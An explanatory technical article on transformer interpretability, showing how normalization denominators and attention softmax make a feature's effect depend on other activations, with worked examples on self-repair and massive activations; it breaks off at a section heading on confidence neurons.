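# How normalization and attention softmax make the effect of an activation's magnitude depend on context

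## Features, activation magnitudes and how later layers read them

A transformer is the type of neural network behind present-day language models. It receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector, a long list of numbers, for each position. A stack of layers revises these vectors, and the model uses the result to predict the next token. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the layers compute, and they usually describe a vector inside the model as a mixture of features. A feature is a direction that stands for some property of the text, such as a mention of a particular bridge, and its activation magnitude is the number that measures how strongly it is present.

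The effect of a given activation magnitude later in the network varies from prompt to prompt. A feature with magnitude 5 can determine the next token in one sentence and make almost no difference in another, because normalization and attention both make its effect depend on other activations. Normalization, which comes before most layers, divides the whole vector at a position by a measure of its size, and every feature at that position contributes to that size. Attention, which carries information between positions, passes its scores through a function called softmax. Softmax divides a fixed total of weight among the positions, so the weight each one gets depends on the scores of the others.

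### The residual stream

A transformer layer does not replace the vector it receives; it adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any depth it equals the embedding of the token at that position (a vector that the model looks up in a table) plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Attention layers bring in information from other positions. MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron) work on one position at a time, passing the vector through a large set of simple units called neurons. One block of the model contains a layer of each type, and McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write its effect as a plain sum:

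new x = old x + attention output + MLP output

After the last block, the model normalizes x once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This produces one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

The stream does no processing. Elhage and colleagues treat it as a channel through which layers communicate. Each layer reads from it by a linear projection and writes to it by addition, and what a layer has written stays there unless a later layer deletes it. If we rotated the whole vector space, and rotated every matrix that touches it to match, the model would behave identically. The individual coordinates of x therefore have no special meaning, and researchers look for meaningful directions instead.

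The plain residual sum is still the usual design. Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* finds GPT-2 (2019) structurally similar to DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4, and *GHC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the residual sum as the backbone of modern language models. Some newer models, such as those in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), instead use hyper-connections, which keep several residual streams side by side. Each layer reads a weighted mixture of the streams and writes scaled copies of its output back to them. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) analyzed the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Flash and found that a typical layer effectively uses about two of the four streams. Each layer still reads a single normalized vector, so the formulas below hold for that vector. But the model computes the mixing weights from the current input, so context can also change a feature's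 effect through those weights. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) warns that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not carry over naturally to models with several.

### Features as directions

In *Toy Models of Superposition* Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave the picture of features its standard form. If features 1, 2, 3 and so on have directions d₁, d₂, d₃ and are active with magnitudes a₁, a₂, a₃, then the vector is

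x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

This is a hypothesis about trained networks, with a good deal of empirical support. It covers only the last step, from magnitudes to vector, which is a weighted sum. The magnitudes themselves are almost certainly complicated, nonlinear functions of the text. A network can also store more features than it has dimensions, because a high-dimensional space has room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions. This is called superposition. It causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, others with nearly perpendicular directions seem slightly active too. The interference stays low as long as few features are active at once.

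Finding the directions takes a second, smaller network. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a model made by the company Anthropic. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each vector from as few of them as it can:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector and each magnitude is zero or positive. Their largest dictionary held about 34 million features. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the model's activations. The features leave up to 35 per cent of the variance unexplained, so any description of a model in terms of such features must include an error term.

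How does a later layer pick a feature out of the sum? Suppose that an MLP neuron reads the stream with a weight vector w. Leaving normalization aside for the moment, its input is the dot product of w and x, and a dot product distributes over a sum:

w·x = w·b + a₁(w·d₁) + a₂(w·d₂) + …

Each feature adds its magnitude times w·d to the neuron's input, where w·d is a number set by the trained weights and is the same for every text. If w·d₁ is 0.5, a magnitude of 6 adds 3 to the input and a magnitude of 12 adds 6. If models computed only such dot products, each unit of a feature's magnitude would always add the same amount to any given later quantity, and a table of dot products would describe the model.

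MLP neurons already make the effect of an activation's magnitude depend a little on context. A neuron applies a curved function to the sum of its inputs, suppressing most negative values and letting positive ones through. Adding 3 to that sum may therefore raise the output by about 3 or hardly at all, depending on the rest of the sum. This nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, whereas normalization and attention have much broader effects.

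### Normalization

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced LayerNorm as a way to keep activations in a healthy range during training. For a vector x with n entries, let μ be the mean of the entries and σ their standard deviation:

σ = √( ((x₁ − μ)² + … + (xₙ − μ)²) / n )

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / σ + β

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The gain γ and the bias β are learned vectors. In practice, a tiny constant added under the square root prevents division by zero.

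Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed a simpler version, RMSNorm, which drops the mean and the bias:

RMS(x) = √( (x₁² + … + xₙ²) / n )

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / RMS(x)

Across several tasks, RMSNorm performed about as well as LayerNorm and cut running time by 7 to 64 per cent. When the entries of x have mean zero, σ equals RMS(x) and the two methods differ only in the bias. This is nearly the normal case in language models. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) found that their hidden vectors have, on average, no component along the uniform vector (1, 1, …, 1), the only component that subtracting the mean removes. Results about one method therefore usually transfer to the other.

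Most of this machinery can vanish into the layer that reads the result. Subtracting the mean is a fixed linear operation, since it deletes one dimension of the space and leaves the rest alone. The gain multiplies each coordinate by a constant, which one can multiply into the reading weights ahead of time. The bias passes through the reading weights and comes out as a constant. After this bookkeeping, a neuron with weights w receives

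w·LayerNorm(x) = (w′·x) / σ(x) + c

where w′ and c depend only on trained parameters. The division stays. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, draw the contrast with batch normalization, an older method used in other networks. At run time batch normalization divides by a fixed estimate from training, so all of it folds away, whereas LayerNorm has to compute its denominator afresh from each vector.

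Feature 1 now contributes a₁(w′·d₁)/σ(x). Training fixes everything in this expression except a₁ and σ(x), the normalization denominator shared by all features at the position. Zhang and Sennrich point out that multiplying x by any positive number multiplies RMS(x) by the same number, so the output does not change. The next layer therefore receives only the proportions between features, and its input stays the same if every feature at a position doubles in magnitude along with the rest of the vector.

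The normalization denominator is the same for everything that one layer reads at one position, so Elhage and colleagues (2021) treat it as a variable weight on all the paths that pass through a given normalization. They note that paths through different layers are hard to compare, because each is divided by different denominators.

### Attention

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, each adding its own output to the stream. Take one head, and let x̂ₜ be the normalized vector at position t. The head multiplies x̂ₜ by a matrix W_Q to get a query, and multiplies the vector at every position u, up to and including t, by a matrix W_K to get a key. The attention score is the dot product of query and key:

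score(t, u) = (W_Q x̂ₜ)·(W_K x̂ᵤ) = x̂ₜᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x̂ᵤ

Implementations also divide the score by a constant, which folds into the weights. Softmax then turns the scores into attention weights:

weight(t, u) = exp(score(t, u)) / Σᵥ exp(score(t, v))

The sum runs over all the positions v that the head can see from t, so the weights of one query add up to one. Finally the head multiplies each visible vector by a value matrix W_V and an output matrix W_O, and adds the results in proportion to the weights:

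output(t) = Σᵤ weight(t, u) · W_O W_V x̂ᵤ

The four matrices appear only in two products. W_Qᵀ W_K, which Elhage and colleagues named the QK circuit, determines where the head attends. W_O W_V, which they named the OV circuit, determines what the head copies from there and how that affects what comes later. The formulas have changed little since. Raschka lists rotary position encoding and grouped-query attention as the main changes to attention in recent models. With rotary encoding, the matrix between query and key also depends on the distance between the two positions. In grouped-query attention, several heads share their keys and values. In both cases, the head still multiplies attention weights by contents.

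Features affect an attention head's output in two ways. First, they are part of the vectors the head attends to. Here they behave much as they do for a neuron, because the output is linear in those vectors once the attention weights are given. Analyses that freeze the attention weights rely on this linearity. Second, features help determine the attention weights. The score multiplies the vectors at positions t and u, so a feature at t affects it only in combination with features at u. Each weight also depends on all the other visible positions, because their scores appear in the softmax denominator.

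Splitting the work between the QK and OV circuits has observable effects on a model's predictions. Elhage and colleagues examined models with a single attention layer and no MLPs, and found heads that raise the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The QK circuit makes "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and the OV circuit raises the probability of "mind" and "bay" when "keep" is attended to. Since the OV circuit's output for "keep" doesn't depend on which word is attending to it, the same head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

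### What a magnitude means

The raw number a attached to a feature is arbitrary until the length of its direction vector d is fixed. Doubling d and halving a gives the same vector in the residual stream, so the change has no effect on later layers. Templeton and colleagues remove this ambiguity by scaling every direction to length one and defining the feature activation as the raw number times the direction's original length. This puts magnitudes from the same dictionary in the same units, but it does not determine whether equal magnitudes have the same effect.

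Templeton and colleagues found a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Suppose it has magnitude 5 at some token. To explain why it is 5, we look at the text and the earlier layers that wrote along the feature's direction. To find out what 5 stands for, we look at other texts that activate the feature. Its strongest activations are nearly all on references to the bridge itself, while weaker ones also occur on similar bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. To find out what 5 does to later layers and the output, we have to intervene on the feature or calculate through the weights that read it. Templeton and colleagues test the last two separately, as a feature's specificity and its influence on behaviour. A feature could track the bridge perfectly and still have no influence if no later layer read its direction. In studying how the meaning of a magnitude depends on context, we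 take that meaning to be the magnitude's effect on later features, attention weights and logits.

Elhage and colleagues compare reverse-engineering a transformer to recovering readable source code from a compiled program, with the weights corresponding to the program. In a compiled program, the bytes that encode "add" make the processor add every time. The numbers in the registers change the sum, but they can't change the operation or make it count for a tenth as much. The effect of an activation's magnitude in a transformer is less fixed. The weights supply a factor for a magnitude of 5, but how much of the result reaches later layers also depends on the normalization denominator and the attention weights, both of which are partly set by the other active features.

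### Three ways to measure an effect

The most literal test is to change the activation and run the model again. Setting it to zero is ablation, or removal. Replacing it with the value it took on another prompt is activation patching, which, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain, also goes by the names of causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation. *PatchLens* (2026) gives a simple case. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter records an activation during the first run, inserts it at the same place in a run on the second prompt, and checks whether the answer moves toward "Paris". Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define the effect as a difference in some measure L of the output, often the gap between two logits:

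effect = L(run with a set to a′) − L(original run)

Removal is the special case in which a′ is zero.

The result of patching depends on which prompts are compared and on the direction of the patch. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda compares the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", whose answer is "Mary", with a version in which Mary gives the bag and the answer is "John". Patching between them shows where the model holds the information about which name occurs twice, but not how it recognizes that a name should come next, since both prompts call for one. Inserting an activation from the run with the desired answer into the other run tests whether that activation is enough to produce the answer. Patching in the opposite direction tests whether the desired answer becomes less likely when the activation is replaced.

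Patching needs a separate run for every activation. A prompt of 1,024 tokens gives Chinchilla 70B, a model made by Google DeepMind, 2.7 billion neuron activations, as Kramár and colleagues calculate. Attribution patching replaces all those runs with an estimate from the gradient, the rate at which L changes as the activation changes:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) × ∂L/∂a

When a′ is zero, this is gradient times activation with a minus sign. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for every activation in the model. For individual heads and positions on a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, Nanda puts this at roughly 30,000 times faster than patching each one separately. The method is fast because it treats L as linear in a, which can make the estimate wrong. If an output rises one for one with a until a reaches 1 and then stays flat, removing the feature at a = 3 lowers the output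 by 1, but gradient times activation gives an estimate of zero. Nanda found the estimate decent for small pieces, such as the output of one head, and bad for large ones, such as a whole residual stream vector.

The direct effect leaves out everything that happens in between. It counts only what a component contributes to the logits by way of the final residual stream, without passing through any later layer. Baroni and colleagues compute it by subtracting the component's output c from the final vector r:

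direct effect(c) = LN(r)·W_U − LN(r − c)·W_U

where LN is the final normalization and W_U the unembedding. Many researchers use a shortcut called direct logit attribution, which keeps the denominator at the value it had in the original run, so that the contributions of all components simply add up. For the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues found that the shortcut missed the true direct effect by 49 per cent of its average size. Since the two calculations differ only in the denominator, that figure is a measure of how much the denominator matters.

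A component's total effect, which ablation measures, is the sum of its direct effect and its indirect effects through later layers. McGrath and colleagues compared the total and direct effects in a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family on prompts that ask for facts, holding the normalization denominator fixed when they computed the direct effect. The two measures were poorly correlated in all but the late layers. For most prompts and layers the direct effect was larger, even though ablation also deprives later layers of the component's output. When the researchers removed one attention layer, a later one often compensated for part of the loss, a form of self-repair. Both measures are valid, but they capture different effects, so a claim that a feature "matters" is incomplete unless it specifies the measure.

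### Interaction

None of these measures, applied to one feature at a time, shows whether its effect depends on another feature. For that one needs four runs. Let f(a, b) be some later quantity, as a function of two magnitudes, with everything else about the prompt held constant. The interaction of the two features is

f(a, b) − f(a, 0) − f(0, b) + f(0, 0)

which is the amount by which their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. For a weighted sum such as f = 2a + 3b it is always zero. For the product f = ab, with a = 2 and b = 3, it is 6 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 6, the whole of the output. Removing either feature alone costs 6, and gradient times activation also assigns 6 to each. The two scores add up to 12 for an output of 6, and neither discloses that the feature would have done nothing without its partner. An attention head produces products of just this form when one feature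 raises the attention weight on a position and another supplies the content there.

The size of an interaction also depends on where in the computation one measures it. Suppose that two features add a and b to the same attention score. Their interaction in the score is zero. Softmax first exponentiates the score, and the interaction in exp(a + b) is (exp(a) − 1)(exp(b) − 1), which is nonzero whenever both features are present.

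## How normalization ties each feature's effect to all the others

The normalization denominator is easiest to analyze as a length. The length |x| of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and RMS(x) is |x| divided by √n, where n is the number of entries. Apart from the fixed linear steps that fold into the next layer's weights, RMSNorm and LayerNorm therefore both turn x into u = x/|x|, a vector of length one in the same direction as x.

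### The derivative of normalization

Suppose that a feature changes slightly, so that x becomes x + δ, where δ is a small vector. The squared length becomes

|x + δ|² = |x|² + 2x·δ + |δ|²

When δ is small enough for us to ignore the last term, the new length is about |x| + u·δ. Only the part of the change that points along the current vector alters the length. Dividing x + δ by the new length, and again ignoring terms in δ², gives the movement of the normalized vector:

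change in u ≈ (1/|x|) (δ − u(u·δ))

In matrix form, the derivative of x/|x| is (1/|x|)(I − uuᵀ). The identity matrix I leaves every vector unchanged, and uuᵀ extracts a vector's component along u, so I − uuᵀ removes that component and keeps the rest.

The factor 1/|x| applies to every change at the position, whichever feature it comes from. A small change perpendicular to x has half as much effect when x is twice as long, even if the extra length comes from unrelated features. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) prove in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* that, with the gain included, RMSNorm cannot magnify a small change by more than the largest gain divided by RMS(x).

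Because of the factor I − uuᵀ, a change along the current vector has no effect. This agrees with Zhang and Sennrich's point that rescaling the whole vector leaves the output alone. It also means that a growing feature saturates. As its magnitude rises, x turns toward the feature's direction, so more of each further increase lies along u, where normalization removes it. Take a feature with magnitude a, and let everything else at the position be perpendicular to it and have length R. The next layer then receives the feature at a strength of

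reading = a / √(a² + R²)

While a is much smaller than R, the reading rises almost in proportion to a. Later it flattens out, and it never reaches 1.

### Two features, worked through

Suppose a position has two perpendicular features with magnitudes 3 and 4. Then x = (3, 4) has length √(9 + 16) = 5, so the next layer receives 0.6 and 0.8 after normalization.

Now double the first feature and leave the second alone. With the denominator still at 5, the first reading would double to 1.2. But the new vector (6, 4) has length √52, or about 7.21, so the first reading rises only to 0.83 and the second falls from 0.8 to 0.55. A neuron that reads only the second feature gets 31 per cent less input, although that feature's magnitude is still 4. Further doublings continue the pattern:

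| First magnitude | Second magnitude | Length | First reading | Second reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 5.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 4 | 7.21 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| 12 | 4 | 12.65 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 24 | 4 | 24.33 | 0.99 | 0.16 |

For small changes the derivative gives the same answer. At (3, 4) it is the matrix

[ 0.128  −0.096 ]
[ −0.096  0.072 ]

Raising the first magnitude from 3 to 3.1 should therefore move the readings to 0.6128 and 0.7904. The exact values are 0.6126 and 0.7904. Adding (0.3, 0.4), which points along x, leaves the first reading unchanged to first order, because 0.128 × 0.3 − 0.096 × 0.4 = 0. The −0.096 entries are the effect of each feature on the other's reading. For perpendicular features, this entry is minus the product of their two readings, divided by |x|, so the effect is strongest between features that make up much of the vector and negligible between two small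 ones.

### Overlapping features

Because of superposition, the features in a large dictionary can't all be perpendicular. With directions of length one, the squared length of x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … expands to

|x|² = (a₁² + a₂² + …) + 2(a₁a₂ d₁·d₂ + a₁a₃ d₁·d₃ + …)

The first bracket contains the square of each feature's magnitude. The second contains a cross term for each pair of features, where d₁·d₂ is the cosine of the angle between their directions. Magnitudes of 3 and 4 give a length of 5 when the cosine is zero, 6.08 when it is 0.5 and 3.61 when it is −0.5. In the last case, adding the first feature to the second shortens the vector from 4 to 3.61. An extra feature can therefore raise or lower the readings of others, depending on what else is active.

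Small overlaps between features can add up. Suppose that 300 features are active, each with magnitude 1, and that every pair has a cosine of 0.01. The features' own squares contribute 300 to the squared length. Each of the 44,850 pairs adds a cross term of 0.02, for a total of 897, about three times as much. If the cosines were equally small but random in sign, the cross terms would nearly cancel. The denominator therefore depends on which features occur together, and computing it requires the angles between them as well as their magnitudes.

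The constant b and the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder also add to the length, so both affect the readings of the features the autoencoder found.

### Does a magnitude still have a fixed meaning?

Magnitudes at one position can still be compared with each other after normalization, because dividing them all by the same number preserves their ratios. After the doubling in the example, the readings of 0.83 and 0.55 have the same ratio as the magnitudes 6 and 4. A layer that only compares features therefore gets the same result at any length of x. For instance, a neuron that is active when its input is above zero, and that adds no constant to that input, is active for the same directions of x whether x is long or short. At the end of the model, dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change which token is most likely.

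This argument fails for constants, because the input to a neuron is (w′·x)/σ(x) + c, and c doesn't shrink when the denominator grows. If a neuron reads the second feature in the example and has c = −0.7, its input before the doubling is 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1, and it is active. Afterwards its input is 0.55 − 0.7 = −0.15, and it is inactive. The argument also fails for thresholds. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces the MLP layers of a model with transcoders, sparse substitutes whose features stay at zero until their input passes a threshold. A change in the denominator can push such an input across the threshold while every ratio stays the same. Softmax is sensitive to the denominator too, because it depends on the differences between logits rather than their ratios. A larger final denominator makes the model less confident in the same top token, and some neurons act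 through this effect.

The ratios also hold only within one position and one layer's input. An attention head combines vectors from many positions, each normalized with its own denominator. A layer computes its output from the normalized vector but adds that output to the unnormalized stream. An output of length 5 changes a stream of length 10 a lot and a stream of length 200 only a little, so the balance between old and new features depends on the stream's length even when the ratios among the old features don't.

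The other objection is that removing one feature usually changes the vector's length very little. If a feature perpendicular to the rest accounts for 1 per cent of the squared length, removing it multiplies the length by √0.99, a drop of about 0.5 per cent. In general, removing a small share s of the squared length reduces the length by a fraction of about s/2. If a few hundred features are active and roughly perpendicular, most must account for less than 1 per cent each. Treating the denominator as constant is therefore a good approximation when one ordinary feature is removed.

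Things change when the removed share is large, whether it belongs to one very large feature or to many ordinary ones:

| Share of squared length removed | Remaining length | Other readings multiply by |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.5% | 1.005 |
| 10% | 94.9% | 1.05 |
| 50% | 70.7% | 1.41 |
| 90% | 31.6% | 3.16 |
| 99% | 10.0% | 10 |

Removing one feature that holds 1 per cent of the squared norm raises every other reading by 0.5 per cent. Removing 50 such features together raises the remaining readings by 41 per cent, which is more than the 25 per cent given by adding their separate effects. This automatic rise is one source of self-repair.

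Large perturbations cause the same problem and are common in practice. Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values, instead of zero, to change a model's output noticeably. Flipping the sign of a perpendicular feature leaves its square, and therefore the vector's length, unchanged. Multiplying it by −5, as they did for one group of features, makes its square 25 times as large. A feature with 1 per cent of the squared length would then lengthen the vector by 11 per cent and weaken every other reading by a tenth. Ameisen and colleagues also made the same perturbations in the original model and in a replacement that holds the denominators fixed. The effects in later layers often pointed in similar directions but differed greatly in size. They suspect this is because the replacement leaves out changes in the denominators, though they did not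 isolate that cause.

The argument from size also leaves out differences between prompts. No ordinary feature changes the denominator much by itself, but most of the active features change from one prompt to the next, and together they can change the denominator a good deal. A magnitude of 5 can therefore have a nearly fixed effect under small changes to one prompt and a different effect on another prompt, which is compatible with both objections.

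### Growth with depth

The residual stream's length also changes systematically from layer to layer. Heimersheim and Turner observed in 2023 that it grows exponentially with depth in the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia model families, and Ameisen and colleagues found the same growth in an 18-layer research model at Anthropic. In GPT-2 XL it grows by about 4.5 per cent per layer, doubling roughly every 16 layers. If an early layer writes a feature and no later layer changes it, the feature keeps its magnitude in the stream, but its magnitude after normalization halves over those 16 layers.

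Heimersheim and Turner conjectured that this growth makes room for new information. To delete a feature of magnitude a, a layer would have to write −a along the same direction. But the layer receives only a/|x|, so it can't write the right amount unless |x| is predictable. It is simpler to write new features at a larger magnitude, which increases |x| and so shrinks the old features after normalization.

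If so, a model must repeatedly amplify old information that later layers still use, and attribution graphs contain chains that do this. Ameisen and colleagues gave their model the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" and traced its answer with a separate transcoder for each layer. The graph contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. A cross-layer transcoder, in which one feature can write to all later layers, reduced the path to features in layer 1. The chain fits the conjecture but doesn't prove it, since a model might strengthen a useful feature for other reasons. Either way, magnitudes aren't directly comparable across layers, because a magnitude of 5 is a larger share of the vector in an early layer than in a late one.

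### Massive activations

At a few positions, a handful of coordinates have massive activations, which are hundreds or thousands of times larger than typical values and can dominate the denominator. They usually occur at the first token. They are an exception to the rule that individual coordinates have no special meaning, although the architecture doesn't determine which coordinates they are. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, compared three versions of the model Pythia-410m with different random seeds and found that the three largest coordinates were different in every version. Earlier work they cite attributes the alignment of massive activations with individual coordinates to the Adam optimizer, which scales each parameter's training updates separately.

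*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces massive activations through Llama and Qwen models. In Qwen3 8B, which has 72 layers if attention and MLP layers are counted separately, layer 14 injects the large values and the residual stream carries them forward. Layers 70 and 72 then cancel them by writing nearly equal values of opposite sign. Between injection and cancellation, the other layers' contributions to the coordinates holding these values are typically a hundred to a thousand times smaller.

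The injecting layer is usually an MLP. In Llama 2 7B, its output in an affected coordinate is approximately λ(s·h)², where h is the normalized input, s is a trigger direction and λ is a very large constant. The output is therefore huge when h lines up with s, but close to zero for most inputs. The first token lines up reliably because it can attend only to itself, always with a weight of 1, so early attention layers apply the same linear map to it on every prompt. In all seven models that Sun and colleagues tested, more than 98 per cent of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise traces the values in Qwen3-4B to a single layer, where unusually large normalization gains first amplify the first token and the MLP then amplifies it much further. From there on, the token's vector has almost the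 same length and direction in every middle layer and on every input tested. This regularity may explain how late layers can cancel the values, since a layer can learn to write a fixed amount.

Such a value makes normalization shrink the other features at its position. Suppose that those features have a combined length of 30 and that one coordinate has the value 1,000. The total length is then 1,000.4, and the next layer receives the other features at 3 per cent of the strength they would have without the large coordinate. A magnitude of 5 at such a position has almost no effect on the next layer. Sun and colleagues observed this near-erasure in Llama 2 7B, where the vectors of different affected tokens had cosine similarities close to 1 after the injecting layer, although they had differed before it. The resulting vector is nearly constant, and attention heads can use it as a default place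 to attend, known as an attention sink.

Once a coordinate dominates, making it even larger barely changes the vector's direction. This saturation, seen earlier in the two-feature example, also appears in the 7-billion-parameter models that Sun and colleagues trained. Training without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised the largest activation from about 3,800 to 12,300, yet the attention sinks became weaker and the model's predictions slightly worse. One coordinate doesn't always dominate, however. In a 51-million-parameter model, McClendon and colleagues found that removing the largest coordinate changed the RMS at its position by only about 5 per cent, which means it contributed about a tenth of the squared length. Many other coordinates were nearly as large. In fully trained Pythia models, by contrast, a few coordinates are much larger than the rest.

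There is evidence that models use large coordinates to control the strength of everything else. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, studied coordinates that are large at most positions, not just the first. Let r be the absolute value of such a coordinate divided by the length of the whole vector, and let its gain be at most ε times the largest gain. They prove that

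RMS of the output ≤ largest gain × √(1 − r² + ε²r²)

In one of their models, the large coordinate had a gain as low as 0.004, while most gains were close to 1. With a gain that small, the bound falls from 1 to 0.44 times the largest gain as r rises from 0 to 0.9. The coordinate counts fully in the denominator, but its small gain nearly removes it from the next layer's input, so its main effect is to shrink the other coordinates.

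Cheng, Zheng and colleagues (*Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations*, 2026) tested this in Wan2.1-1.3B, a video-generation transformer. When they set the massive activations at selected tokens to zero, the next block added 1.3 to 1.5 times as much to the residual stream at those tokens. When they raised the activations to 2.5 times the largest value at any token, the attention and MLP outputs both fell to about half. The MLP output at unmodified interior tokens hardly changed, as expected, because normalization uses a separate denominator for each position.

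It is less clear whether language models need this control. Qiu and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter models and capped the activations in the residual stream. Training failed with a cap of 100. It succeeded with a cap of 1,000, but the final loss, a measure of prediction error, rose from 1.964 to 1.970. They also replaced normalization with DynamicTanh, a function that squashes each coordinate separately, so that no coordinate can reduce another's output. The largest activation fell from 6,000 to 73, and the loss rose to 2.216. When they instead kept normalization and added a learned gate that could rescale its output directly, large activations shrank and the loss fell slightly. Qiu and colleagues conclude that rescaling through outliers is essential to training, though they leave open why.

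Sun and colleagues, by contrast, found that their DynamicTanh model predicted text as well as the standard one, though its activations were also much smaller. The two studies used different training settings. Qiu and colleagues could train their plain DynamicTanh model only at a much lower learning rate than their baseline, which may explain part of its higher loss. Both groups found that models with a suitable architecture can do without massive activations, but their results differ on how much removing normalization worsens prediction.

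Massive activations may also arise because they limit gradients during training. Normalization scales gradients by the same factor of 1/|x| as they pass backward through it, so a large activation shrinks the gradient at its position. Chen and colleagues found that the first token, to which many later tokens attend, typically receives gradients 10 to 100 times larger than other early tokens do, and they propose that massive activations grow there to reduce these gradients. When they weakened the gradients by other means, massive activations shrank while attention sinks remained, as this explanation predicts. McClendon and colleagues then removed large coordinates one at a time and found that the gradient at the token was inversely proportional to the token's RMS, whichever coordinate they removed.

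## What trained models do with the normalization denominator

The shared denominator lets any feature at a position change the effect of all the others. Researchers have studied whether trained models rely on this by removing single attention heads, examining neurons that act through the denominator, and taking normalization out of the model.

### Self-repair through the final denominator

McGrath and colleagues observed self-repair when they removed whole attention layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for it in single attention heads on ordinary text. They worked with models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and LLaMA families and with up to a million tokens of the Pile, a large public text collection. They replaced one head's output at a time with the output that the same head gave on unrelated text, and compared two changes:

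self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit directly and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

When Rushing and Nanda removed an attention head, they expected later heads and MLP layers to account for nearly all of the recovery in the logit. To check, they froze the outputs of all later heads and MLP layers, once with the normalization denominator also frozen and once with it free to change. Letting the denominator change restored a significant part of the lost logit, even though no later layer could respond.

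The reason is in the algebra. Let S be the final denominator in the original run and S′ the denominator after the removal. If nothing else downstream changes, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

When the denominator falls, S/S′ is greater than 1, and the first term amplifies what the other components contributed to the correct token's logit. Suppose this logit is 15, the head directly contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.3 and the second is −0.51, so removing the head lowers the logit by 0.21 instead of 0.5. The 2 per cent change in the denominator offsets more than half of the effect of removing the head because it rescales the whole logit, and the head supplied only a thirtieth of that.

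Rushing and Nanda suggest that the denominator falls because a head's output often points partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream, especially when several components promote the same next token. Removing an output with 2 per cent of the stream's length shortens the stream by 2 per cent if the output points in the same direction as the stream, but by only 0.02 per cent if it is perpendicular to everything else. The replacement output comes from unrelated text and has no such alignment, so it does not restore the length. For one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, S/S′ was above 1 on 91 per cent of the tokens where the head had its largest direct effects.

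To estimate the size of this effect, Rushing and Nanda took each head's self-repair, subtracted the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLP layers, and attributed the remainder to the denominator. On the 2 per cent of tokens where a head had its largest direct effect, the remainder averaged around 30 per cent of that direct effect across many layers. Because the ratios on individual tokens were so extreme, they limited each one to between 0 and 100 per cent before averaging, and they treat the average as a sign that the effect exists, not as a precise measurement. Elsewhere they describe the 30 per cent as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and a self-repair of 0.3, and the denominator accounts for 0.15, then the denominator's contribution is 30 per cent of the direct effect but half of the self-repair.

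Self-repair differed widely between heads in the same layer, and for a single head it ranged from almost nothing on some tokens to more than the whole direct effect on others. The result can also depend on how a head is removed. In Pythia models, the attention and MLP parts of a layer read the same input, so only the final normalization comes after a last-layer head. Setting such a head's output to zero could reduce the norm of the residual stream by about 5 per cent, and sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been contributing to it. For a head in GPT-2 Small, however, replacing the output with zeros, an average output or an output from unrelated text changed the denominator by similar amounts.

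The other sources of self-repair included small sets of MLP neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output and cancel less when the head is ablated. Rushing and Nanda regard the self-repair due to normalization as a side effect of the arithmetic, since training doesn't prepare a model for ablation. Their result is therefore mainly a warning that ablation mixes the loss of a head's own contribution with a rescaling of everything else. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the denominator fixed. Whether models use the denominator on unmodified text is a separate question.

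### Confidence neurons

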